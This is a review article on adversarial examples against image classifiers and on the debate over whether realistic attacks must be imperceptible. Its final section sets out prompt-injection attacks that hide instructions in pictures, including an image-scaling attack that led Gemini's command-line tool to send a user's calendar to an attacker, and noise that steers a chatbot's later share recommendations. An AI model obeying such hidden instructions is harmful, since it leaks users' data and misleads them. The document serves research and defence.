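# Do realistic attacks on image classifiers need to be invisible?

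## Adversarial examples and the limits placed on an attacker

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "bicycle" or "stop sign". Its input is a long row of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. To build a classifier, engineers start with a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. They run it on labelled pictures and adjust the parameters until its labels mostly match the correct ones. Websites use classifiers to screen uploads and phones use them to recognise faces, so some people have a reason to want a wrong label.

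An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses this wide definition, under which the input need not resemble any normal picture. Much of the research has used a narrower definition, in which the attacker takes a picture that the model labels correctly and changes it too slightly for a person to notice. The US standards institute NIST (2025) still describes adversarial examples as similar to an original sample. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which attackers would have to make their changes invisible, and found none.

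### From a laboratory finding to standard rules

The narrow version began with an experiment in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to each picture's pixel values that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They succeeded on every picture they tried, even though the changes were too small to alter what the pictures showed. In one set of photographs, the network labelled all the altered versions "ostrich". The average change there was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

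The direction of a change to an image affected accuracy far more than its size. On handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% under random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, but much smaller changes designed to cause errors reduced it to zero.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues had independently developed a similar method in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013). Both groups used the model's gradient, the list of derivatives that shows how fast the model's error rises or falls as each input number changes. Their aims differed slightly. According to NIST, Biggio and colleagues looked for malicious inputs that the model would classify as benign with the highest confidence, whereas Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change.

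A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why such small changes are enough. Suppose a model multiplies each of its $n$ input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $m$, and an attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the total, the total grows by $\epsilon m n$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. If $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.007$, which is about one brightness step, the total grows by roughly 10.5. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Their best-known picture, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints, shows a panda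 that a network labels "gibbon" after such a change.

These results gave researchers a problem that a computer could score without human help, which explains much of its popularity. If an attacker may submit any picture, someone has to label each one, but a labelled picture that the attacker has changed only slightly keeps its label. In the lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) gives this as the reason for the limit, calls the resulting problem a "toy game" for basic research, and says that researchers misunderstand it when they take invisibility to be the point. Some early tests support this. In the 2014 experiments on handwritten digits, the attacker could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the full brightness range, which is easy to see but leaves the digit readable.

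Others tied the limit more closely to human eyesight. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues chose their set of allowed changes to capture "perceptual similarity between images", and presented resistance to those changes as a security guarantee. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty defence papers that followed the same standard rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly drawn picture and may alter it only within a numerical limit. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes a "standard" threat model (a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do) and finds it unclear how that model applies to deployed vision systems.

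### The attacker's problem and the robustness score

Under the standard rules the attacker looks for the change

$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta,\, y).$$

Here $x$ is the starting point, the original picture written as a row of numbers, and $y$ is its correct label. The attacker adds the row $\delta$ to $x$. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output moves away from $y$. The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ is the size of the change, and the norm bound $\epsilon$ is the largest size the rules allow. The subscript $p$ determines how size is measured. With $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any single number, with $p=2$ it is straight-line distance, and with $p=0$ it is the count of numbers changed.

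Computing an exact solution is infeasible for most networks, so attackers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step, $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, which moves every number in the picture by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its derivative. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps and brings the picture back inside the limit whenever a step takes it outside.

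The usual score averages the outcome over the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p(x,y)}\big[\mathbb{1}\big(f(x+\delta_{adv}) \neq y\big)\big].$$

The function $f$ gives the model's label, and $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when that label is wrong and 0 when it is right. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures and labels drawn from the data distribution $p(x,y)$ (this $p$ is unrelated to the one in the norm). Gilmer and colleagues note that researchers call this quantity "adversarial robustness", although as written it is an error rate, so lower is better. Leaderboards usually show the complement, the share of pictures that the model still gets right.

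*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker's limit is 8/255, so a brightness value of 120 can move anywhere from 112 to 128. The most robust model correctly labels 93.6% of 10,000 pictures before the attack and 75.28% after it, so the error rate in the formula is 0.2472. In 2017, the best CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues labeled 46% of pictures correctly under their strongest attack.

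Both are hardened models, meaning that their makers trained them to resist adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues did this by choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make the worst-case loss as small as possible on average:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Hardening usually costs some ordinary accuracy. The model with 93.6% trails the best ordinary one by 5.9 percentage points.

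The score can overstate a model's security for two reasons. First, it is an average over randomly drawn pictures, but an attacker who is free to choose the picture can pick one from the quarter on which the model fails, or from the 6.4% that it gets wrong with no alteration. Second, a weak search misses changes that would fool the model, which makes the model look safer than it is. Gilmer and colleagues cite later work that overturned the reported scores of 18 defences.

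### What the attacker knows and wants

In the white-box setting, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can easily compute the gradient. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs, called queries, and see the outputs, though Goodfellow reserves "black box" for an attacker with no information about the model at all. Some systems return a confidence score for each label, while others return only the label, which gives the attacker less information. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model and attack that, since the resulting adversarial examples often work on the target model too.

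An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. Any error will do for someone trying to avoid being identified by a face recognition system, but someone who wants the system to open a door must be identified as a person with access. A targeted attacker picks a label $t$ and minimises $L(x+\delta, t)$ instead of maximising $L(x+\delta, y)$.

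### Five levels of constraint

An attacker's knowledge and goals don't determine what the attacker may submit. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five possibilities. Their differences can be illustrated with a hypothetical marketplace website that bans fireworks and runs a classifier on every picture users upload.

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives a picture and may change it only in ways that a person cannot detect when comparing it with the original. The site's own photographer has taken the picture of a rocket, and a clerk compares the seller's file with the photographer's copy.
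- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker again receives a picture but may change it visibly, so long as its content stays recognisable. With no clerk to worry about, the seller tints the photograph purple and draws lines across it, and buyers can still see which rocket it is.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that a person would take for a real input. A prankster who wants the site to block harmless goods uploads an ordinary photograph of red candles with long wicks.
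- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a required kind of content or payload. The seller needs some advertisement for rockets, and a collage with hand-drawn lettering will do.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything. The prankster uploads coloured static that the classifier labels "fireworks".

These levels are only partly nested. For a given starting point, every indistinguishable change also preserves content, which Gilmer and colleagues treat as true by definition, and unconstrained input includes all the other levels. The levels in between overlap. The purple rocket preserves content but would look suspicious to a moderator, while the candles look entirely normal but were not made from an original, so there is no content to preserve. An indistinguishable change is also non-suspicious if the original is a genuine photograph, because the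 result looks just as real. A content-preserving change produces a content-constrained input if the original already had the required content.

Where one level contains another, an attacker with the wider freedom can always copy the attacker with the narrower one, so a model cannot truly be safer against the freer attacker. When an evaluation reports that it is, Gilmer and colleagues call the result "hardness inversion" and read it as a sign that the evaluation was incomplete, for instance because the attack algorithm got stuck. A defence that holds against indistinguishable changes may still fail against a freer attacker who can tint the image purple.

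The norm bound does not correspond to any of the five levels. A small enough $\epsilon$ guarantees an indistinguishable change, but it excludes many other invisible changes. For example, shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but it produces a large distance under any of the usual norms because nearly every pixel value changes. An $\epsilon$ large enough to allow this shift would also allow changes that anyone can see.

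"Unconstrained" inputs also differ from "unrestricted" ones. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit pictures with no norm bound and no starting image, to models that had to answer "bird" or "bicycle" or else abstain. An attack counted only if every human judge agreed that the picture was plainly one of the two and the model confidently gave the other label. Coloured static is a legitimate unconstrained input but an invalid entry in this contest, so "unrestricted" inputs are closer to the content-constrained level, although the paper also calls its attackers "unconstrained". The contest needed human judges because there was no original image to supply the correct label.

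### Three separate claims

Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. People often conflate the claims that real attacks need not be invisible, that real attackers do not use gradients, and that they need no knowledge of machine learning, perhaps because this example fits all three.

An attack can use a classifier's gradient and still be visible. A fireworks seller with a copy of the marketplace's classifier could use its gradient to compute a garish border that changes the label from "fireworks" to "lampshade". NIST's list of white-box methods includes a similar laboratory attack that used printed eyeglass frames, visible to anyone in the room, to mislead face recognition.

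An attack that doesn't use the model's gradients can still take expertise to devise. The Boundary Attack, one of NIST's black-box examples, needs only the labels that the model returns. It takes a random walk along the border between two labels and discards the steps that fail. Someone without training in machine learning would be unlikely to invent it. An attack without gradients can also be hard to see, because this kind of search can end very close to the original picture.

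The third can also hold without the second, because a novice can run somebody else's code. In his lecture, Goodfellow recommends CleverHans, a free library with ready-made versions of many of the strongest attacks. A person who knows no machine learning may still be highly skilled at something else. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) stresses how heavily real attackers rely on expertise in their own field.

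The claims also need different evidence. A single successful attack with a visible change, even in a laboratory, proves that invisibility was unnecessary against that system. A single success by someone untrained likewise proves the third claim. The second claim is about what attackers actually do, so it needs records of real attacks, and even those may not settle it. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose paper's title states the claim, concede that they cannot be certain of it, because it is extremely hard to prove from a finished picture whether its maker computed a gradient or made an educated guess.

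## The 2018 search for a system where changes must be invisible

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product, service or system that someone would have good reason to attack, and where the attacker would have to make only indistinguishable changes. They did not run an experiment. They held that anyone who studies a set of constraints on attackers for the sake of security should be able to give at least one convincing example of it, preferably from the real world. They found examples for the other four levels of constraint, but reported in July 2018 that "at the time of writing" they "were unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability".

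Gilmer and colleagues accept that many attackers would benefit from subtlety, but they were looking for cases where it is required. An attacker whose change is hard to see can more easily deny having made it, and may be able to use it for longer before anyone notices. If an invisible change fails, though, an attacker who only prefers subtlety can still try a visible one or start from a different picture. A model that withstood every invisible change would be safe from attackers who had no other option, but it would push the others towards visible changes, which researchers who follow the standard rules never test.

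### Who is watching, and what they can compare

An attacker has to make an indistinguishable change only if somebody checks the input, that person can compare it with the original, and the attacker cannot switch to a different original. Every scenario Gilmer and colleagues describe lacks at least one of these conditions. The scenarios cover machine learning in general, so some involve sound or software instead of pictures.

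In one scenario, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid for it, and has to get past an automated system that looks for copies of the broadcast. The human observers are the viewers, who are accomplices. They know what a normal broadcast looks like, but they want to see the match and will put up with odd cropping or a large border. The pirate only has to keep the match watchable, which is a content-preserving constraint. Pirates already evade detection by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and some have hidden films inside 360-degree videos to get past YouTube's copyright checks.

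A person who posts compromising pictures of someone else on social media faces the same level of constraint, because the pictures must clearly show the victim. The people who see them are bystanders, who neither help the attacker nor guard the site. They have usually not seen the unaltered file, so they cannot tell how much the posted version differs from it. They may well report a picture for what it shows, but not for changes to its pixels.

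The voice-assistant scenario needs the most assumptions. An attacker hides a command in a voicemail or a television advertisement to make a device in someone's home unlock a security system or buy something. The audio must not make a person in the room suspicious, but that person has no clean recording to compare it with, so it only has to seem innocuous. Earlier experiments had produced both commands that sound like meaningless noise and commands hidden in audio 99% similar to a clean recording. Gilmer and colleagues leave open how much less suspicious the second kind would be, because that depends on where the device is. They also point out that the attack needs a device that does not confirm the command aloud. If the attacker can accept a spoken confirmation, the command presumably doesn't need to sound innocuous.

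In the face-recognition scenario, a group of people banned from a site wants to get any one member inside. Cameras compare every face with the ban list, while patrolling guards check that visitors' faces are visible and watch for odd behaviour. The guards do not know all the banned faces, so they can judge whether a visitor looks like a normal person but cannot compare the visitor with that person's undisguised face. The group can choose which member to send. Without guards the attackers could wear anything, but with guards present they are limited to disguises that look like a real, mostly uncovered face.

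Malware usually doesn't have to fool a human observer. It has to get past a statistical detector and still do its damage, which makes it a content-constrained input. Malware authors control the whole file, and Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that they would start from a randomly drawn malicious program, as the standard rules assume, let alone alter only a few of the features the detector measures. Sophisticated authors already encrypt the harmful part of a program and randomise the code that decrypts it. Senders of image spam have similar freedom, as do trolls who want to get any objectionable picture onto a social network.

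A thief who tries to unlock a stolen iPhone X through its face recognition does so with nobody watching. The phone checks a depth map of the face as well as an ordinary image, and the thief has to build a physical object that its sensors will accept. This may be hard, but no person will compare the object with anything. Gilmer and colleagues cite a press report of hackers who said they had already fooled the system.

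### Motivating examples that they rejected

Gilmer and colleagues also reviewed the examples other researchers had used to justify the standard rules. They asked whether the rules fitted each example and how likely a motivated attacker would be to choose such an attack over one that involves no machine learning. They rejected several examples, including the stop sign, which an attacker could knock over instead.

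Sharif and colleagues, who made the printed eyeglass frames, imagined an attacker at a checkpoint who must pass for a particular authorised person. Gilmer and colleagues expect a guard to be there too. Since face recognition makes mistakes, the guard may have instructions to compare the picture that the system returns with the person at the gate, and a pair of glasses would not fool the guard. The attacker would do better with a high-quality prosthetic disguise that fools both the guard and the system. If the guard does not compare them, the attacker only has to avoid looking suspicious, so the change still does not need to be invisible.

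Mikhailov and Trusov suggested a licence plate that traffic cameras misread. This example comes closest to giving a reason for subtlety, because police may stop the car for something else and look at the plate. However, people can review the camera's pictures, and a driver who receives someone else's ticket can challenge it in court, so a misreading would achieve little except to guarantee a human review. A driver can instead use a clear spray meant to overexpose photographs of the plate, a retractable cover or fake mud, all of which work on human reviewers as well as on software.

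Papernot and colleagues had suggested an attack in which a cash machine reads a cheque as being for more than the amount written on it. A bank teller who examines the image of the cheque will see that it does not match the transaction, and the bank will reverse the payment sooner as a result. Traditional forgery leaves no such mismatch, and criminals already use it without fooling any machine learning system.

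In the last two cases, invisibility works against the attacker, because anyone who checks can still read the true number on the plate or the true amount on the cheque. These are judgements about plausibility, though, and Gilmer and colleagues give no figures for how often a person reviews a plate or a cheque. Where nobody does, an invisible change might succeed, but so might a visible one.

### Norm bounds as a measure of visibility

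Gilmer and colleagues also argue that the norm bound is a poor measure of what people see, an objection that would hold even if someone found a system that required invisible changes. The bound excludes the one-pixel shift and treats some very different-looking changes as equal. They reprint a figure by Wang and Bovik in which every picture is the same straight-line distance from a reference image, but some look much more like it than others. Whether someone notices a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look closely, and the norm bound doesn't account for either. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same objection, giving the example of noise on a clear, uniform surface, which is plain to see even though it fits within the limit.

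In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, published the year after the search, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether p-norms match human eyesight. They showed people photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and each participant used the arrow keys to strengthen a change to the picture until it was just noticeable. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks. If a norm matched human eyesight, all just noticeable changes to a given picture would have the same size under that norm.

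People noticed some kinds of change to the panda image at much smaller sizes than others, when size was measured by adding up the changes to all the pixel values (the norm with $p=1$). The fast gradient sign method alters nearly every pixel, and people noticed its changes at a median size of 1,068,581 brightness steps. When the change affected only 96 scattered pixels, the median was 8,928, about 120 times smaller.

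Some other value of $p$ might still have worked, so Sen and colleagues devised a test that covers every $p$ above zero at once. Suppose a change moves $s$ of the picture's numbers by $a$ brightness steps each and leaves the rest alone. Its size is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{s} a^p\Big)^{1/p} = a\,s^{1/p}.$$

Two changes with the same $s$ therefore have equal size exactly when they have the same $a$, whatever $p$ is, so people should start to notice both at the same $a$. In the cat picture, Sen and colleagues altered the red value of 288 pixels. The median participant noticed the change at $a=62$ when the pixels were scattered at random, and at $a=37$ when they were around the cat's eyes. No norm of this kind can account for the gap, because none of them depends on where in the picture a change falls.

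The experiment used only three photographs, but one clear failure is enough to refute a rule that should hold for every picture. Participants also had the advantage of seeing the original first and being able to go back to it at any time. Sen and colleagues note that a human inspector in a real application may not have the original.

Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers to see why researchers used these norms. Of the 27 that used them in attacks, about half did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms matched human perception. The rest gave no justification.

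Invisible changes that a norm bound leaves out can also cause errors. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) describes a fixed, imperceptible one-pixel change that fooled the networks of the time in 30% of cases, without searching for a change that would work. Newer models still have this problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) shifted images by one pixel to imitate a slight turn of the camera. This significantly altered the internal representation that leading models computed for about 40% of test images. A remedy they tested reduced how often a one-pixel shift could fool such models to under 5% and lowered accuracy by about 1%.

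Goodfellow, who wrote the 2018 paper with four others, wants the limit only to preserve the picture's label, so he does not think a better model of human eyesight should be the goal. He uses handwritten digits to show that norms can fail to preserve labels too. One 4 and one 9 are only 2.83 apart in straight-line distance, while a 4 covered in random noise, still recognisably a 4, is 4.8 from its original. The largest change to any single pixel ranks these changes better, because it is 0.3 for the noise and at least 0.76 between different digits (he left out the 1s, many of which look like 7s). This supports his preference for that norm in image recognition, but he still titled one slide "Real Attacks Will not be in the Norm Ball".

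Other researchers have tried to measure more accurately which changes people can see. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces the norm bound with a threat model that includes every change to a natural image that a person cannot perceive. This set contains nearly all of the usual norm-bounded changes and spatial changes such as shifts. Even a perfect version would answer only the objection about measurement. Gilmer and colleagues say the standard rules would still lack a strong security motivation even if norms matched human perception exactly, because they had found no attacker who was restricted to imperceptible changes.

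### What a failed search can prove

Failing to find an example does not prove that none exists, and one good counterexample would overturn the general claim. Gilmer and colleagues allow for this. They call their eight scenarios "sketches", describe them as a first and cursory step, and say that they do not fully understand the systems involved. They do not expect the list to be exhaustive, and they do not say how many products they considered or how they chose them. Four of the five authors worked at Google Brain, which may have given them a better view of deployed classifiers than most researchers had, but the group reports no interviews with attackers or with the people who run these systems.

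The evidence from other people's papers is stronger, because anyone who proposed a defence on security grounds had good reason to describe the most convincing attack available. Yet Gilmer and colleagues found that such papers only occasionally mentioned real-world examples and almost never discussed them at length. They also knew of no applied work that had used the standard rules to secure a real system and analysed the threats to it. If dozens of papers proposing defences contained no better examples than road signs, licence plates and cheques, good examples were probably rare in 2018.

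Other reviewers came to similar conclusions. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field, says the small-change rule "is confusing and adds clutter to the field" until real-world scenarios motivate it. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) suggests the rule appeals to researchers because a model's mistake feels most wrong when a human viewer sees almost no change in the scene. It argues that errors from visible changes matter just as much and may be more common.

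*Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) takes the opposite position, that adversarial examples "have to remain visually imperceivable to humans". Its reason is that anyone can fool a classifier by replacing the input with a vastly different image. This is a good reason to limit changes in some way, but a weaker reason to require that they be invisible, since a rule that changes must preserve the image's content would also exclude such replacements.

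Attackers can usually reach a goal in several ways, so few features of any attack are strictly necessary. The failure to find a system where changes must be invisible is therefore weak evidence about how often attackers choose to be subtle, but it does undermine the assumption that a defender can safely ignore visible changes.

Carlini (2021), in *Adversarial attacks that matter*, asked the broader question "Do we have real attacks yet?" and judged attacks on whether they offered new ideas, targeted a real system and had a suitable threat model. Ad blocking met all three criteria. These criteria concern realism in general rather than invisibility, but other researchers have since proposed possible cases where changes must be invisible.

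### Reasons to study small changes that do not depend on attackers

Gilmer and colleagues criticise only papers that claim a security benefit. They accept that small changes may be worth studying for other reasons, and they point out that the original discovery had no security motive. They write that an error found through optimisation is still an error and worth removing if possible. They suggest that researchers present this kind of work as a contribution to machine learning itself.

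*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide that Goodfellow also co-wrote, gives two such reasons alongside security. The first is to find the worst case. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing any failure. If a capable adversary tries to make the system fail and cannot, that is much better evidence that it will not fail by chance. The second reason is to compare machines with people. A model can match human accuracy on ordinary pictures and still drop to the level of random guessing after changes that would not mislead anyone, which suggests that it reaches its answers in a fundamentally different way from people.

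The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* illustrates the second reason with a photograph of a cat that a model labels "guacamole" after an invisible change. The speaker says this "is not a real threat", because no real attacker is going to make a model label cats as guacamole, but takes it as a sign of something fundamental about machine learning models.

Small changes also happen without an attacker. The 2018 survey *Adversarial Examples* cites wear on a camera's sensor and slight shifts in the kind of data a model receives. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) adds that, in machines steered by cameras, a more robust vision model may make the whole system provably safer. These arguments support testing a model against small changes, but wear and data shifts are not deliberate, so the worst case within a norm bound may overstate their danger.

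Goodfellow defends the standard rules as basic research. He compares them to the fruit fly in biology, which is simple and convenient to study, and says they are "not a current, applied security problem". In a footnote to the 2018 paper, he adds that work on small changes may later matter for security if it reveals something basic about neural networks. The research has also had some benefits outside security. Virtual adversarial training, a method that grew out of it, came first in a thorough comparison of ways to train models when only some of the examples have labels.

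Goodfellow had expected a simple idea to solve the toy problem and then work on inputs that are harder to score. But by 2018 the best defences were those that directly optimised the score on the toy problem, and they failed against changes outside the norm bound.

Carlini and colleagues make a narrower argument for the toy problem's relevance to security. They concede that norm bounds do not match real threats well, and that a model that resists norm-bounded changes may still fail against realistic ones. But they consider it almost certain that a model that fails under the norm bound will also fail under more realistic rules, so resisting norm-bounded changes is a minimum requirement. The argument is sound when the realistic attacker can also make those small changes, as someone who uploads an image file can. It is weaker for the thief with the stolen phone, who has to use a camera and cannot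 set the value of each pixel.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe even this minimum, resistance to norm-bounded changes, as largely unsolved after a decade of work. They still recommend such well-defined problems for scientific understanding, because researchers can measure progress on them properly. Like Gilmer and colleagues seven years earlier, they ask researchers to state whether each paper aims at that understanding or at the security of real systems, and reviewers to judge it accordingly.

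## Cases proposed since then in which invisibility might matter

Since 2018, researchers have described several systems in which a visible change to an image might defeat the purpose of the person making it. As in the 2018 scenarios, it matters whether a person sees the image and can compare it with an original, and whether the attacker could use a different image instead. It also matters here whether the attack fails if someone notices the change.

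### Advertisements that ad blockers miss

Most ad blockers recognise advertisements by their web addresses and the code of the surrounding page. Publishers respond by altering the code, so some developers have built blockers that use the page's visual appearance instead. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) attacks seven such classifiers. Three detect the small AdChoices logo that marks many advertisements, three examine the contents of separate frames on the page, and one searches a screenshot of the whole page.

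Tramèr and colleagues answer Gilmer and colleagues by calling ad blocking "a perfect example where this threat model is entirely appropriate". The blocker runs on the reader's computer, so attackers can download and study it, which gives them white-box access. An ad network has to get a particular advertisement past the blocker and cannot keep trying different ones until one succeeds. Readers should also not notice the attack, because publishers do not want to spoil their own pages.

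The attacks evaded six of the classifiers every time. The seventh, which takes whole pages as input, was the researchers' imitation of Sentinel, an unreleased blocker from the company Adblock Plus. A publisher could defeat it by laying a 99% transparent pattern over the page, which hid every advertisement from the classifier in 20 screenshots from ten news sites. An attack limited to the advertisements, which are all an ad network controls, succeeded 95% of the time on the BBC's site with changes of at most 4/255 per pixel.

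Two of these attacks were invisible but did not use gradients. One classifier reduces each picture to a coarse pattern of light and dark, which small pixel changes hardly affect. Tramèr and colleagues fooled it by adding up to three transparent rows and columns to the logo, a change that is invisible on the page but that a norm bound would exclude. Another classifier matches corners and edges by a fixed procedure that is hard to differentiate, so they used a search that needs only the procedure's output.

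Readers see only the altered advertisement. The advertiser has seen the original and might object to speckles on a product photograph, but also wants the advertisement to get through. The attack still works if a reader notices a faint pattern, because the reader has seen the advertisement. Regulators require advertisements to be clearly recognisable, so any disclosure must stay legible. The constraint is therefore content-preserving, with a strong preference for subtlety. The case better fits another standard rule, the fixed starting point, because the advertising network has to show the advertisement it was paid to show.

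Tramèr and colleagues also showed that a Facebook user could post an altered picture that makes a whole-page blocker remove somebody else's post. The attacker can choose any picture, so it only has to look ordinary.

Outside research, Facebook has repeatedly evaded ad blockers by scrambling the page code that displays its "Sponsored" label. The change is invisible to readers, who still see the same word, but it alters no pixels and requires no gradients. Tramèr and colleagues do not report any publisher altering an advertisement's pixels to fool a classifier. Carlini's favourable verdict on ad blocking in 2021 therefore concerned a threat that was realistic but not documented.

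### Photographs and artworks that their owners alter

People who post photographs of themselves may want to be recognisable to their friends but not to companies that collect faces from the web. *Fawkes* (2020) describes a program that slightly alters photographs before their owner posts them. A face recognition model trained on the altered photographs should then fail to recognise the owner in unaltered ones. The paper calls the users "attackers" and the companies "targets", but only in the technical sense, since the users are protecting themselves. It dismisses earlier methods that dramatically altered the face as impractical for photographs that people want to share.

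Glaze does something similar for artists who do not want image generators to imitate their style. *Glaze* (2023) reports a survey of 1,156 artists. Over 92% found the changes small enough not to disrupt the value of their art, and over 93% believed that the program protected their style effectively.

This case comes closest to requiring an indistinguishable change, because the owner has the original and will certainly compare the two. But the owner also decides how much change is acceptable. Artists who accept a visible change because it does not reduce the value of their work are applying a weaker standard than invisibility. The protection also does not fail just because someone notices it. If a friend spots a faint mark on a photograph, the mark still affects the model, and if a company spots it and discards the photograph, the owner has got what they wanted. The risk is that a company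 will notice the change and find a way to remove it.

Fawkes is also the clearest example of ordinary people using such changes outside research. It had more than 500,000 downloads by 2021, according to *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). The program works out the changes automatically, so users don't need to know anything about machine learning.

The same paper found that the protection did not last. Fawkes, released in July 2020, was ineffective against MagFace, a face recognition model released in March 2021. A rival program, LowKey, released in January 2021, failed against a model adapted from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released the same month. Once a company has collected a photograph, the owner can no longer update that copy, and the company can keep it until a better model is available. The paper warns that false confidence in these tools could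 lead people to post photographs they would otherwise have kept private.

Glaze has had similar trouble. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) reports that its protection often failed even against imitators who made no attempt to get round it. The study asked people to choose between imitations made from protected art and imitations made from unprotected art, so a success rate of 50% would mean that protection made no difference. When imitators used the best single method of removing the protection, the median success rate across artists was 40%. Choosing the best of four methods for each picture gave results indistinguishable from unprotected imitation for most artists. The original evaluation of Glaze put the success rate of such methods at 10% at most, but it asked people whether an imitation was successful, without comparing it with one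 made from unprotected art.

### Instructions hidden in pictures

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and writes a reply. Some also act for their users, for instance by sending email or operating websites. This gives attackers a reason to hide instructions in pictures, which is a form of prompt injection. A user would probably not upload a photograph if they could see an instruction to send away private data written across it.

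The security company Trail of Bits hid an instruction in a large picture that looks harmless at full size. The instruction appears when the system shrinks the picture before passing it to the model. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrates the attack on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's website and programming interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI service Genspark. On the command-line tool, the hidden instruction made it send a user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. This worked because the calendar connection's default setting approved every action without asking the user.

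Shrinking replaces a group of original pixels with a single new one, whose brightness is a weighted average:

$$y = \sum_i w_i x_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of an original pixel and $w_i$ is its weight. Changing the brightness of one original pixel by $d$ steps changes the new pixel's brightness by $w_i d$. If the weights are very unequal, changing a few heavily weighted pixels can alter the small picture a great deal while leaving most of the large one the same. The attacker has to work out which shrinking method the system uses, but does not need the gradient of the model that processes the small picture.

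Later work suggests that success depends heavily on the system. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) adjusted each picture based on the target model's replies and reported success in 84.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1% for attacks that did not adapt. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 300 pictures on four commercial models. They counted a success only if the model failed to report the hidden text at 512 by 512 pixels but reported it after they shrank the picture. The average success rate was 58.75% when they shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 by 128 and 5.60% at 336 by 336. When they placed the pictures on web pages for AI agents to read, about 4% of attempts changed what the agent did.

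Zhao and colleagues measured whether models could read the text at full size, and they do not claim that people could not. An image generator makes each of their pictures from scratch, usually a busy scene such as foliage or woven cloth, so the attacker has no original to imitate. Trail of Bits likewise chose pictures with large dark areas that suited the attack. The user sees only the full-size version and has nothing to compare it with. The attack may fail if the user notices the text, but the picture only has to be non-suspicious. Even that may be unnecessary when an agent fetches pictures by itself, since nobody may look at them.

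Other attacks avoid text and add faint noise to a photograph, much as under the standard rules. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, limited the noise to 16/255 per pixel and compared 6,615 pairs of replies from four open models, with one reply to the clean picture and one to the altered picture in each pair. The noise changed the reply in 66.4% of pairs, but the altered picture's reply included any part of the attacker's message in only 50 pairs (0.756%), and the exact words in two. Changing the reply might be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt a model, but not for one who wants it to recommend a particular web address.

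Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, had more success with a limit of 8/255. In their scenario, an attacker posts an attractive photograph online, and a stranger downloads it and asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot behaves normally until the conversation reaches a topic the attacker chose, such as which shares to buy, and then gives the attacker's recommendation. The attack could still work after more than 25 unrelated exchanges, although the researchers prepared it on conversations of at most eight.

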